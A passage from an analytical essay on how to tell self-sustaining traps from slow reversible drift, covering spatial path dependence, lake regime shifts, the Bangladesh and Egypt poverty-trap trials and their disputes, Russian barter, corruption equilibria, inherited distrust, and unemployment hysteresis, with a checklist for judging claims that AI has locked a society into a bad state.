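- If a + b is positive but below 1/θ, a shock to one place fades as long as other places stay the same, yet the whole system can have several steady states.

Allen and Donaldson suggest some rough values. Crowding makes housing scarcer, which puts a at about −0.33. Old housing survives for the next generation, which contributes 0.33 to b, and density raises productivity by up to 0.08. These values sum to 0.08, so path dependence is possible if θ is below 12.5. One American estimate of θ is 3.3.

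If the productivity effect belongs entirely to b, the fraction of a local shock that remains after a generation is θb/(1 − θa), or about 0.65, so about a third of the damage disappears each generation. In some geographies the system still has more than one steady state, because places affect one another, but a historian who followed a single city might conclude that it has only one. Using American data from 1800 to 2000, Allen and Donaldson (2020) found in *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy* that the effects of small temporary shocks can last for centuries, and that path dependence arises over much of the range of their estimates.

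The conditions also suggest that the stakes might be small. If one site is far better than another, people will end up there whatever happened in the past, so several steady states are most likely where the sites are about equally good. History would then mainly determine the outcome when the choice of site makes little difference. Lin and Rauch (2020) describe an apparent exception in *What Future for History Dependence in Spatial Economics?*. After the Roman Empire fell, English towns collapsed and later regrew near navigable rivers and the coast, which had become better locations for trade. French towns survived on their Roman sites and grew less.

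### Pushes of different sizes

A randomized experiment avoids much of the problem with mixed populations because it assigns the push at random. It is even more informative when the pushes differ in size. For example, the household described earlier has stable states at 2 and 8 and a threshold at 5. If it starts at 2, a gift of 2 raises it to 4, and it falls back to 2. A gift of 4 raises it to 6, and it then climbs to 8. Doubling the gift therefore much more than doubles the long-run gain, which rises from 0 to 6.

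Now suppose that 2 is the only steady state and that half of any gap closes each year. After five years the remaining gains are about 0.06 and 0.13. The larger gift still has twice the effect, but both effects are fading. With a trap, the effect would jump once the push reached a certain size, instead of staying proportional to the push and fading. Balboni and colleagues regard this difference as the main way to identify a trap when people differ from one another.

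Randomization does not guarantee an answer. If every push is too small to reach the threshold, or so large that everyone clears it, researchers will see no jump. A push can change conditions as well as wealth. Karlan and colleagues point out that the best-known antipoverty programs give households an animal along with other kinds of support. A household that has learned a better way to earn a living may stay richer without ever having been in a trap.

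The experiment also has to match the scale of the trap. Karlan and colleagues note that comparing households within one economy will reveal little about a trap that operates across the whole economy. The same applies to social media. If hostility lasts because users provoke each other, changing the feeds of a few scattered users will probably not keep them from relapsing, because the people around them are still hostile. Researchers could then mistake a trap for slow, reversible change, even if changing everyone's feed at once would have ended the hostility for good. They would need to randomize whole communities, as some aid programs randomize whole villages.

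### Raising a cause and lowering it again

Traps are easiest to tell from drift when a cause rises and then returns to its old level. In both cases, the same level of the cause can produce different outcomes on the way up and on the way down, but under drift this gap shrinks if the cause changes more slowly.

The slowly drifting platform settles at 10% hostile users with no algorithm, and each period it closes 2% of the gap between its current level and the level where it would settle. Suppose it settles at 35% with the algorithm at half strength and at 60% at full strength. The company raises the algorithm from zero to half strength, then to full strength, and then lowers it back to half. If the company waits 50 periods at each step, 26% of users are hostile at half strength on the way up and 40% on the way down. If it waits 200 periods, the two figures differ by less than a percentage point.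 In the hostile-posting model, by contrast, the gap between 6% and 100% at a push of 0.05 remains however long the company waits.

Historical events sometimes remove the original cause of a change, which lets researchers see whether the change reverses. After the division of Germany, the country's main air hub moved from Berlin to Frankfurt. Reunification removed the original reason for the move, but the hub stayed in Frankfurt. In *History and Industry Location*, Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2011) conclude that the hub had shifted from one steady state to another, rather than following a change in the two cities' underlying advantages. Lin and Rauch attribute the result to the large cost of building a hub, which outweighs the differences between locations. This evidence covers only one industry in one country.

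*Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) covers many more cases. Before railroads, traders in North America had to unload their boats at rapids and carry the goods overland, a practice called portage. Towns grew at these sites. Richmond, Virginia, for example, began at the falls of the James River, where inland tobacco growers met oceangoing ships. Canals and railroads made portage obsolete in the nineteenth century. If only natural advantages mattered, the towns should have shrunk relative to other places, but Bleakley and Lin found no sign of decline more than a century later.

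The main rival explanation is that people stay because old buildings and roads are still useful, in which case the towns are declining very slowly. Bleakley and Lin checked this for housing and found that only a small part of today's housing dates from the portage era, and that part is smaller in portage towns than elsewhere in their sample. Housing is also no cheaper or more plentiful there than in other places of similar density. They could not rule out some other large, durable asset, but a simpler explanation is that people and firms want to be near one another, and portage determined where they gathered.

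Researchers have different explanations for why portage left a permanent mark when bombing did not. Bleakley and Lin suggest that Japan's terrain makes some sites much better than others, while the American South and Midwest are flatter and offer many similar sites. Takeda and Yamagishi say it is because people tend to expect recovery after a war. Scale may matter too. Lin and Rauch report in their review that the sizes of whole cities usually recover from temporary shocks, while there is more evidence of permanent change in particular industries and most of all in neighborhoods. For instance, an 1854 cholera outbreak in one London parish still predicts differences in house prices.

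### Lakes, where the cause can be reversed on purpose

Researchers can't divide and reunite a country as an experiment, but ecologists can run a similar experiment on a pond. In a shallow lake, plants keep the water clear, and clear water lets in the light that plants need. Fertilizer runoff can feed enough algae to shade out the plants, and the water may then stay murky even after the runoff falls to its old level.

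Schröder, Persson and de Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, reviewed 35 ecological experiments and judged that only 21 were designed in a way that could test for such states. Of those, 13 found them and 8 did not. So alternative stable states exist, but they are far from universal, even in systems that researchers can manipulate. The textbook example, shallow lakes, is now in dispute. Davidson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns in shallow lake chlorophyll-a* that the long-term data on algae do not fit the theory.

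Ecologists have also looked for early-warning signals. As a system nears a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations should grow and each reading should look more like the last. In the hostile-posting model, about 34% of a small disturbance remains after one period when the push is 0.05, and 78% remains when it is 0.09. At the tipping point, where the push is about 0.096, all of the disturbance remains.

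Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake and saw warning signals more than a year before its food web had finished changing (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011). Pace and colleagues fertilized a lake until such signals appeared and then stopped, and the algal bloom subsided (*Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings*, 2017). The signals worked in both experiments, but neither result shows a trap. The second lake's recovery would be expected if the change was slow and reversible, but also if the lake had a threshold it had not yet passed.

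The signals can mislead. A platform that closes only 2% of any gap per period always recovers slowly, though it has no tipping point. A sudden shock can carry a system over its threshold with no warning. *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) used simulations to show that studying only systems that collapsed produces too many false alarms, because systems that collapse purely by chance often show the same patterns beforehand.

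### A checklist for claims about AI

Anyone who reads that an AI system has locked a society into a bad state can ask:

1. What are the two stable states, and under what shared conditions could both exist? A loop between an algorithm and its users is not an answer.
2. Has the cause really gone? If the algorithm is still running, persistent harm is no evidence of a trap.
3. How long did anyone watch afterward, compared with the normal speed of recovery?
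4. Could a mixture of different people, or of different communities, produce the same pattern?
5. Did pushes of different sizes have lasting effects out of proportion to their size?
6. Did the study change conditions for a group large enough to contain the feedback, including what its members expect of each other?
7. When the cause went up and came back down slowly, did the outcome return by the same path?

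A clear yes to the last question is strong evidence against a trap over the range the study covered. A no is evidence for a trap only if the changes were slow enough for the outcome to settle at each step.

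## Do poverty traps exist?

Economists have studied poverty more closely than any other suspected trap, and it is unusually easy to experiment on. Researchers can give cows to randomly chosen families and return years later to see how many each family has. Yet economists still disagree about whether the best-known experiment found a trap.

### How poverty could sustain itself

The most studied mechanism combines an expensive asset with a lack of credit. Suppose a farm laborer saves $20 a year but loses a tenth of her savings each year to illness, floods and other emergencies. Her savings level off at $200, where the losses equal what she adds. A cow costs $500 and would earn her another $150 a year, but she can't buy part of a cow, so she remains a laborer. If someone gave her the cow, she could save $170 a year, and her wealth would climb toward $1,700. She therefore has two stable levels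 of wealth, with a threshold at $500. A loan would also get her out of the trap, since interest at 10% would cost only $50 a year, but nobody will lend to her.

This trap disappears if there are cheaper ways to start. If the same laborer could buy a $100 goat that earned $30 a year, she would own one within seven years. She would then save faster, buy another, and pass $500 without help. Kraay and McKenzie think most poor people are in roughly this position. In a survey of 2,200 small urban businesses in Sri Lanka, 10% of owners had started with $100 or less. Experiments that gave owners $100 or $200 found average returns of about 5% a month in Sri Lanka and at least 20% a month in Mexico, although women in Sri Lanka earned almost nothing on the money.

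The evidence for a trap is better where there is only one way to make a living. Bandiera and colleagues describe a study that followed 55 herding households in rural Ethiopia for 17 years. Herds tended to grow above a threshold of 15–20 cattle and shrink below it. A family needs about that many cattle to migrate to better pasture each season.

An older explanation is hunger, since people who eat too little can't work hard enough to earn more food. For this loop to create a trap, a 1% rise in income must improve nutrition by enough to raise income by more than another 1%. In cash-transfer experiments, a 1% rise in income increased food consumption by between 0.03% and 0.78%. Even at the top of that range, a 1% improvement in nutrition would have to raise earnings by about 1.3%. Bandiera and colleagues consider this unlikely for most adults, though better nutrition seems to raise the productivity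 of people who eat far too little. Food is also cheap relative to wages in most places. Kraay and McKenzie cite a calculation that the calories for a day's activity in rural Maharashtra, India, cost less than 5% of a day's wage. A hunger trap is more plausible during a famine, or across generations, because malnutrition in early childhood reduces what people can earn as adults.

In 1943, the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan proposed that a whole economy could also be stuck because its industries depend on one another. A shoe factory in a poor country has few customers, but if other factories opened at the same time, their workers could buy the shoes. Suppose a factory costs 10 to set up and earns 4 + 12s, where s is the share of other industries that have also built factories. A factory that opens alone loses 6, while one that opens alongside all the others gains 6. Building becomes more profitable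 as more industries build, which is called a strategic complementarity. Each industry builds only if it expects more than half of the others to build, so the economy can stay with no factories or with all of them. Foreign trade can eliminate the bad outcome. If each factory could earn another 7 from exports, it would make a profit even if it opened alone.

These mechanisms all lead to the idea of a big push, such as giving the laborer a cow or getting more than half of the economy's industries to build factories at once. The government could then withdraw its support from those industries, whereas a single subsidized factory would need the subsidy forever.

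### Have poor countries stayed poor?

Some poor countries have stagnated. Income per person in Burundi was $347 in 1960 and $396 in 2010, after adjusting for inflation, and people in Haiti and Nicaragua were slightly poorer in 2010 than in 1960. But Kraay and McKenzie found that such stagnation is rare. They ranked 110 countries by income in 1960 and calculated how fast each fifth grew between then and 2010. The poorest fifth grew by an average of 2.2% a year, compared with 2.1% for the richest fifth and 1.9% for all countries. Even the poorest tenth grew by 1.8% a year.

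This is strong evidence against the claim that poor countries generally stay poor because they are poor. It also makes a higher threshold less worrying, because countries that keep growing will eventually cross it. At 2.2% a year, the median country in the poorest fifth would take about 45 years to reach the income of the richest country in the next fifth. A trap based on bare subsistence is a poor explanation even for the stagnant countries. Nicaragua in 1960 was seven times as rich as Burundi, so the same subsistence level could hardly have held both back. The evidence for a savings trap is also weak. Saving rates rise with income, but the rise comes at such low incomes that poor countries can grow through it.

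Some countries could still have been trapped despite these growth figures. Growth rates in the poorest fifth had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so a country one standard deviation below the average hardly grew. The second-poorest fifth averaged only 0.9%. A country could also be trapped in relative terms. If it has 5% of the income of the richest countries and grows at 2.2% while they grow at 2.1%, it will still have only about 5.3% of their income after fifty years. Even within a growing country, millions of households can be stuck in poverty.

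### The Bangladesh trial

The strongest evidence that households can be stuck in poverty comes from a program run by BRAC, a large development organization based in Bangladesh. Balboni and colleagues followed 6,000 extremely poor households for 11 years. In 2007, BRAC gave about half of them, chosen at random by area, a productive asset worth about $490 (adjusted for local prices). The women who received the assets could choose from several kinds, and 91% picked a cow. BRAC also provided training, health support and help with living expenses for the first 40 weeks. The other households could join the program after 2011.

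The villages looked like the textbook model of a poverty trap. Poor women worked as farm laborers or maids, which required no assets, while richer women raised livestock, which paid better. Most households had either very few productive assets or many, and the cow moved the recipients into the gap between the two groups.

Balboni and colleagues then compared what each household had just after the transfer with what it had four years later. They estimated a threshold of $504, slightly more than the price of a typical cow. Households that started above it tended to gain assets, while those below it tended to lose them. By 2018 the gap between the two groups had widened, and those that had started above the threshold had more land, better work and higher consumption. Balboni and colleagues suggest that a cow alone may not be enough. For instance, if the market is too far to reach without a cart,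 a woman who has a cow but no cart may have to give up her business.

They also estimated which occupation would be best for each household if it could afford any of them. Only 2% would do best by specializing in wage labor, but 98% relied on it when the study began. If these estimates are right, almost none of these women were poor because they lacked ability.

However, BRAC randomized who received a cow but not what else they owned, so households just above the threshold might have differed from those just below it in skill, health or location. Balboni and colleagues checked this in the villages that had not yet received the program. Households with slightly more assets there were more likely to lose them, so having slightly more did not seem to be a sign that a household would have prospered without the program.

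### A challenge to the result

In a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Karlan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in seven other programs that gave poor households large assets. One was a later BRAC program in Bangladesh, and the others were in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. None showed convincing evidence of a threshold. In Peru and the later Bangladeshi program, households gained assets on average at every starting level, and in Ghana and India they lost assets on average at every level. Karlan and colleagues note that this does not rule out a trap, because the data may be too noisy to reveal one or the threshold may lie outside the range the transfers reached.

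They then reanalyzed the original data and raised two objections. One concerns the use of logarithms to measure assets. Four years after the transfer, 8.4% of households reported no productive assets, and zero has no logarithm. Balboni and colleagues used a formula equivalent to adding 1,000 taka (about $54) to everyone's assets before taking the logarithm. This amount determines how much weight the average gives to a household that loses everything. The table's middle column shows how many households would have to go from 10,000 taka to 20,000 to cancel out one that goes from 10,000 to zero. The last column gives Karlan and colleagues' results for the real data.

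| Amount added to everyone's assets | Doublings that cancel one total loss | Average change in the Bangladesh data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 taka | 13.3 | Losses at every starting level |
| 100 taka | 6.7 | No threshold |
| 1,000 taka | 3.7 | Losses below 9,309 taka ($504), gains above |
| 10,000 taka | 1.7 | Gains at every starting level |

Karlan and colleagues think 100 taka is a reasonable choice, because that is roughly what a very poor household's small farming tools are worth.

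Their other objection is about geography. To calculate a household's assets after the transfer, Balboni and colleagues added the local price of a cow to the value of what the household already owned. That price varied between areas, and for nearly half of the households it was above the threshold by itself. Among the 1,549 households that owned nothing at the start, 769 counted as above the threshold and 780 as below it, purely because of where they lived. Overall, the local cow price explained four times as much of the variation in who was above the threshold as households' own assets did.

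Areas with expensive cows were also generally wealthier and better educated, and 42% of them suffered from river erosion, compared with 75% of the areas with cheap cows. When Karlan and colleagues analyzed the two groups of areas separately, the S-shape disappeared. They also found that households in the comparison group, which had received no cow, accumulated assets faster where cows were expensive, so something else about these areas was helping poor people.

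### The original authors' reply

Balboni and colleagues replied in May 2026. They proposed adding the value of the cheapest asset that poor households own in each sub-district before taking logarithms, which brings back a curve much like the original. They also pointed out that when a population is mixed, any average curve is a poor guide to whether particular households are trapped. This second point is a good answer to the claim that the table's other rows disprove a trap, but it also weakens their best-known result, the S-shaped curve, which was an average too.

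On geography, they argued that the villages without the program already show the effect of local conditions alone, and that a trap can exist in one area but not in another. They also pointed to the test for a drop in the chance of losing assets as wealth rises, which rejects a single steady state both where cows are cheap and where they are expensive.

That last result is probably the best remaining evidence for a threshold, but it isn't very robust. Karlan and colleagues found the drop when they sorted households into ten equal-sized groups, but not when each group covered an equal range of assets. Households on either side of the drop also did not grow further apart in the long run. The geographic objection therefore seems more serious to me than the one about logarithms, and the reply does not fully answer it.

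Both sides agree that the program itself worked. Karlan and colleagues confirmed that it produced large average gains in assets, income and consumption.

### Randomizing the size of the push

A trial in southern Egypt avoided the main weakness of the Bangladesh study by randomizing how much each household received. In *How Big Does a “Big Push” Need to Be?*, Assaad, Osman and colleagues (2026) studied 3,469 poor households in 435 small settlements. A lottery assigned each settlement to receive assets worth 11,000 Egyptian pounds per household (about $700), half that amount, or nothing. Most households chose goats or sheep. The half-transfer group also received less of most kinds of accompanying support, such as home visits.

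A household that owned nothing beforehand would have 5,821 pounds' worth of assets after the half transfer or 11,642 after the full one, at the prices of the final survey. If a threshold lay between those two amounts, the household would afterward lose assets in the first case and gain them in the second. Because a lottery decided which amount it got, differences in skill or location can't explain the result. The researchers repeated the comparison for households that had started with more, which moved the tested range up by the value of what they already owned.

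After 40 months, both groups were clearly better off than households that had received nothing. Total assets were 8,156 pounds higher with the half transfer and 13,161 pounds higher with the full one, and monthly consumption was 276 and 240 pounds higher. But the larger transfer did not lead to faster growth afterward. Relative to the comparison group, assets grew by about 2,300 pounds after the half transfer and shrank by about 1,100 after the full one. A threshold in the tested range should have produced the opposite pattern. One likely reason is that the full-transfer households used the extra animals to produce food for themselves rather than goods for sale.

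The trial also shows how easily researchers can infer a poverty trap where there is none. Among households that received the same transfer, those that started out richer generally gained more assets afterward. Researchers who tested only one transfer size could have mistaken this pattern for a threshold.

However, the result covers only a limited range of possible thresholds. Both groups would have cleared a threshold below 5,821 pounds. A cow cost about 27,500 pounds, and even the full transfer left a household that began with nothing far short of that price. The Egyptian trial therefore did not test for a threshold at the price of a cow, where Balboni and colleagues placed theirs. It also had little statistical power among the better-off households and could have missed a trap that affects only a few people.

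If there is no threshold, a charity can help twice as many families by giving each half as much. But IFPRI's *Can simpler, cheaper poverty graduation programs still deliver?* (2026) describes a cheaper program in rural Ethiopia that modestly increased savings and livestock income but did not lead to lasting improvements in consumption or food security. This might mean that the program gave families too little to get past a threshold, or simply that less help had a smaller effect.

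### Lasting benefits are not proof of a threshold

A household can stay richer without ever having been trapped, if training permanently raises what it can earn or if the gain fades too slowly to detect during the study. The same ambiguity arises in another long follow-up of this kind of program. Gollin (2025), in *Long-Term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra-Poor Program*, summarizes a trial in which Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma followed very poor Indian households for ten years after a large asset transfer. The benefits grew for seven years and persisted at ten, when consumption was 0.6 standard deviations higher and income 0.3 higher. A main reason they lasted was that recipients moved into better-paid wage work, often by migrating. Growing benefits are what one would expect if the transfer had carried people over a threshold, but it may have given them the means to look for work elsewhere,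 which doesn't require a minimum number of animals.

In another Ethiopian program, the benefits faded. As Assaad and colleagues report, Barker and colleagues (2024) found that households without the program gradually caught up with the recipients, and concluded that there was no trap. Households that catch up without help can't have been stuck. If the recipients had fallen back instead, the program might just have been too small to free them from a trap. Kraay and McKenzie describe a similar case in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where new wage jobs allowed the comparison group to grow as fast as the recipients.

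Comparing transfers of different sizes doesn't always show whether a poverty trap exists either. Kondylis and Loeser (2021), in *Intervention Size and Persistence*, examined 38 estimates from 14 developing countries and found that the effects of larger cash transfers did not last longer than those of smaller ones. They note that either a poverty trap or ordinary diminishing returns could explain this.

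### Who is trapped?

The disagreement is easier to understand if some poor households are trapped and others are not. Jee's *Escaping the Poverty Trap* is the most ambitious attempt to count the trapped households. It combines data from 27 randomized trials of cash and asset transfers, covering 75,000 households in 17 countries. For each trial, Jee estimated how much households produce with a given amount of assets and how much of that output they consume. What remains after consumption and wear becomes next year's assets, which gives a transition curve for each type of household.

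In about 60% of the trials, the average curve had more than one steady state. But in a typical trial only about 25% of households were trapped, with a range of 10% to 26% under different assumptions. That is much lower than the 59% of households that Bandiera and colleagues estimate are below the threshold. Some households below the threshold are productive enough to escape without help. Others are so unproductive that they would fall back after a transfer of any size. Others are close enough to the threshold to save up for the cow by cutting their spending for a while.

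Jee's thresholds are close to the prices of things households buy. Jee estimates a threshold of $547 for Bangladesh, where a cow costs $488, and $974 for a Kenyan program, where a metal roof costs $774. Households just above the threshold were 42% more likely to own a cow than those just below it, while chicken ownership hardly differed.

These numbers depend on Jee's model, which assumes that a more able household produces proportionally more at every level of assets. Jee also has to infer ability from a few years of income, which also reflects luck. Assaad and colleagues object that the method still relies partly on comparing households with different assets, the kind of comparison that would have misled them in Egypt. So the 25% is best read as a rough estimate that could change substantially with better data.

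Smaller studies also suggest that traps affect only some people. Bandiera and colleagues describe a reanalysis of data on the Ethiopian herders that found a threshold only for households of above-average ability. The rest were heading for a small herd no matter how many cattle they started with. In northern Kenya, a program similar to BRAC's had lasting benefits for people in good mental health but little benefit for people with severe symptoms of depression.

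Research on poverty traps gives reason for caution about claims that AI has trapped a whole society. Economists studying poverty have had random assignment, a cause they can measure by counting cows, and up to 11 years of data, which is far more than anyone has for a social media feed. Balboni and colleagues still conclude only that at least some of the households in their study were trapped, and acknowledge that they can't say which ones.

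## Can institutions, norms and job markets get stuck?

In theory, corruption, distrust and unemployment are better candidates for traps than poverty is, because they depend more on what other people do, while a poverty trap depends mostly on what one family can afford. They are also harder to study, because researchers cannot randomly assign honesty to some of a country's districts and not others. Most of the evidence therefore comes from history, and it is more convincing when the bad state outlasted its cause while other conditions stayed the same.

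### Barter, unpaid debts and tax evasion in Russia

*Institutional Traps and Transition* (Polterovich, 1999) defines an institutional trap as an inefficient but stable norm. Anyone who abandons the norm alone is worse off, although everyone would gain if they all abandoned it together. The paper's main examples come from Russia after the government freed prices in 1992.

Prices soared, and firms wanted to spend their money before it lost its value, but the banks could not keep up. A transfer within Moscow could take two weeks, and some firms found it easier to fly bags of cash between cities. Bartering goods was often cheaper. Polterovich describes four forces that then entrenched barter. Each firm that joined made it easier for the others to find partners (the coordination effect), and firms became better at arranging long chains of swaps (learning). Barter also became tied to tax evasion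 and to a new class of intermediaries who made their living from it (linkage), and people were reluctant to change habits that worked (cultural inertia). By 1997 inflation had fallen dramatically and the banks had improved, but by various estimates barter still made up 50–80% of exchanges between producers, a persistence Polterovich calls hysteresis.

The timing does not fit that account very well. Surveys of firms cited in *Law in Transition and Development* (Marin 2004) put non-cash payments at 8% of the total in 1992, when prices were rising very fast, and at 54% in mid-1998. *The Transmission Mechanism to Barter* (Noguera 2004) reports a correlation of −0.63 between monthly barter and inflation. If most barter appeared after inflation had fallen, it can hardly be left over from the period of high inflation. Polterovich mentions in a footnote that high returns on government bonds, which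 kept cash expensive in 1997 and 1998, are another possible cause.

Barter then collapsed. Russia had a financial crisis in August 1998, and by February 2003 non-cash payments were below 10%. Marin explains this as an escape from a trap in banking. Banks could not tell safe firms from risky ones, so they charged everyone a high interest rate. Safe firms turned to barter, which left the banks with riskier borrowers and kept rates high. The banks bought government bonds instead of lending to firms. When the bond market collapsed, they had to lend to firms again. They cut their rates, safer firms came back, and rates could fall further. Barter in Ukraine rose and fell at about the same time, although Ukraine had neither Russia's oil exports nor its large devaluation, which supports the banking explanation.

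But the same facts can be explained without a trap. Noguera found that increases in government debt predicted increases in barter, while changes in interest rates and tax revenue did not. On this account, government borrowing left firms too little credit, so they bartered until credit became available again. A return to heavy government borrowing could have distinguished the two accounts, since barter should have stayed low if the economy had escaped a trap. *Barter for Price Discrimination?* presents another model, which has multiple equilibria and correctly predicts more barter where a few firms dominate a market. But that prediction concerns market power, so its success does not show that a second equilibrium exists.

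Unpaid debts are a slightly different case. A firm whose customers did not pay could not pay its suppliers, and the suppliers kept delivering for fear of losing their customers. A firm that insisted on payment could expect the same treatment from its own creditors. Bankruptcy law was useless when nearly everyone was in default. This is a convincing coordination effect, but official policy also made the problem worse. From 1995 to 1997, any money that reached a blacklisted debtor's account went automatically to the state, so these firms had little reason to collect what others owed them.

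Polterovich also argued that modest tax cuts could not end tax evasion, because evaders would go on evading and honest taxpayers would pay less. In 2001 Russia replaced income tax rates of up to 30% with a flat rate of 13%. *Myth and Reality of Flat Tax Reform* (Gorodnichenko, Martinez-Vazquez and Sabirianova Peter, 2009) compared households' spending with the income they reported, found that evasion fell substantially, and ruled out changes in enforcement as the explanation. So evasion was not stuck in the way Polterovich feared, unless the cut was large enough to act as a big push. The government could have tested that exception only by restoring the old rates and seeing whether people stayed honest.

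### Why bribery can be each official's best choice

The coordination effect is easiest to see in corruption, where, as Polterovich points out, each official's risk of detection falls as more officials take bribes. Suppose an official earns 10, can take bribes worth 6, and loses 20 if caught. The chance of being caught is 50% if no other official takes bribes, and it falls steadily to zero as all the others join in, because investigators are overstretched and colleagues don't report each other. Corruption also harms every official, honest or not, by an amount that rises from 0 to 8 as it spreads.

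| Share of other officials who take bribes | Chance of detection | Payoff from honesty | Payoff from taking bribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10 | 6 |
| 20% | 40% | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| 40% | 30% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 20% | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 0% | 2 | 8 |

An office has two stable states, all honest and all corrupt, with a threshold at 40%. Each official gets 10 in the honest state and 8 in the corrupt one, but an official who becomes honest alone in a corrupt office gets only 2.

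A temporary shock can move the office from the good state to the bad one. Polterovich notes that Russian officials' salaries became insignificant next to the bribes the newly rich could offer. If bribes double from 6 to 12 for a few years, they exceed the expected penalty of 10 even in an honest office, so everyone starts taking them. When bribes fall back to 6, everyone keeps taking them because nobody gets caught.

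Harsher punishment does little in this situation. Doubling the penalty to 40 raises the threshold to 70%, but where 90% of officials take bribes, the expected penalty is still only 2. Inspection that does not weaken as offenders multiply is more effective. If outside inspectors kept the chance of detection at 40% regardless, the expected penalty would be 8, and honesty would be the only stable state. Hong Kong made its anticorruption commission independent of the police in 1974 for a similar reason. (Software that checked every transaction might do the same job, though it would also give more power to whoever controlled it.)

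### Reputation that belongs to a group

The officials in the payoff table could escape the bad equilibrium if they all agreed to be honest from tomorrow. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, explains that this might not be enough, because employers and business partners see only a noisy record of each person's past and so also judge people by what their group has done.

Suppose half of all cheaters escape detection and keep a clean record. In a group of 100 where 20 people have cheated, 90 have clean records, and 89% of those are honest. In a group where 80 have cheated, 60 have clean records, but only a third of those are honest. If employers give responsible jobs only to people who are more likely than not to be honest, a clean record will get someone from the first group such a job, but not someone from the second. Young members of the second group then have little reason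 to stay honest, and the next generation inherits the same reputation.

Tirole derives such stereotypes from a group's history, not from people's expectations about which equilibrium others will choose. A promise to reform therefore changes little until the old records stop mattering. Distrust can become a trap because it also harms new members and gives them a reason to cheat, so it can persist after the original cheaters retire.

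### Diplomats who could park anywhere

Diplomats at the United Nations provided an unusual test of whether people carry such norms with them. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking tickets in New York. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) studied the more than 150,000 unpaid tickets that diplomats from 149 countries had accumulated in about five years.

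None of the diplomats faced a penalty for unpaid tickets, so incentives alone don't explain why their behavior differed by country. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year, while those from Canada, Norway and Sweden had none. Diplomats from countries that rank as more corrupt had more unpaid tickets. Going from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's corresponds to about 80% fewer violations, and income does not explain the pattern. Fisman and Miguel also looked for signs that governments punished offenders at home, but found little press coverage and no tendency for early violators to leave New York sooner.

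This is good evidence that norms survive a move to a new environment, but the conditions that formed those norms had not disappeared, because the diplomats still worked for their home governments and would eventually return. Some of their restraint also wore off, as violations rose with time spent in New York. The proportional rise was fastest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, although this difference between countries is not statistically significant when each diplomat is compared only with his or her own earlier behavior.

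In October 2002 the city gained the power to take diplomatic plates from repeat offenders, and unpaid violations fell by more than 98% almost immediately. So the bad behavior did not persist once the city could enforce the rules. Parking lacks the feedback in the bribery example, because the city could take one car's plates no matter how many other drivers were offending. Fisman and Miguel could not test whether diplomats would have kept obeying the rules if enforcement had stopped after a few years, because it continued.

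### The slave trade and trust

The transatlantic and Indian Ocean slave trades had largely ended by 1900, but people from African ethnic groups that lost more members to them are less trusting today, even of relatives and neighbors. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon (2011) found this in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* by combining historical records of the trade with surveys of more than 20,000 people in 17 African countries. Distrust made sense during the slave trades because people sometimes sold members of their own communities. Most of the effect seems to come from beliefs and values that people carry with them, rather than from the institutions where they now live.

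In *Historical Legacies* (2007), Nunn had already proposed a trap that could explain such legacies. In his model, severe outside extraction pushes a society from secure property and high production into insecurity and low production, and the society stays there after the extraction ends.

The survey evidence fits this model, but it also fits distrust that is slowly fading toward a single steady state. The cause of the distrust is certainly gone, but other conditions did not stay the same, as the test requires, because colonial governments came and went and new states replaced them.

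### Why neighboring places can mislead

Studies of this kind may also overstate the precision of their estimates. Suppose a researcher compares 400 villages in 20 valleys, and the villages within each valley are practically identical. The data then contain about 20 independent observations rather than 400, and the true margin of error is about 4.5 times as wide as the usual formula gives. A t-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) of 5 would shrink to 1.1, below the value of about 2 usually required for statistical significance.

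The economist Morgan Kelly argues that much of the research on historical persistence has this problem. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly generated maps of random noise in which nearby points resembled each other, and found that one map could appear to explain another with high statistical significance. Real studies often report suspiciously strong results. Of the 25 that Kelly examined in *Understanding Persistence* (2020), 14 had a t-statistic above 3.3, and six had one above 5.1. When Kelly applied three basic checks for geographic trends, the effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer significant.

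Hans-Joachim Voth defended the field in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (2021), and there are also defenses of individual studies. Nunn and Wantchekon had already adjusted their margins of error for distance. They also found that people in Africa are more trusting the farther they live from the coast, from which slavers did most of their raiding, and that this pattern does not appear in other parts of the world. In 2013, Koen Deconinck and Marijke Verpoorten got similar results from a later survey that covered more countries. Their results make a fluke in the first survey unlikely, but they do not answer Kelly's objection, because a new survey of neighboring groups has the same geographic patterns as the old one.

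A better answer is to compare places that are close together. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Melissa Dell, 2010) compares districts on either side of a boundary. Until 1812, Spain's colonial government forced men from one side to work in its mines. Household consumption on that side is still about 25% lower. However, Dell traces the difference partly to land ownership and roads, so the two sides no longer have the same conditions. The effect may have persisted because roads and estates last a long time.

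Kelly's warning about method has held up well. Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson showed in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (2024) that strong geographic patterns can produce false findings even with the usual corrections. History may still have lasting effects, but a striking correlation between an old event and present-day regional differences is weak evidence of a lasting effect and even weaker evidence of a trap.

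### Does unemployment outlast recessions?

Unemployment in Western Europe rose from about 3% in the early 1970s to about 11% in the mid-1980s and stayed high after the original shocks had passed. Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, suggested that people with jobs were setting wages without regard for people who had lost theirs.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, and their union asks for the highest wage that it expects will keep all 100 employed. Ten workers then lose their jobs in an unexpected slump. The remaining 90 control the union, and they ask for the highest wage that will keep 90 people employed. If everyone expects demand to recover, employment stays at 90 even after it does, because the 90 take the benefit as higher pay.

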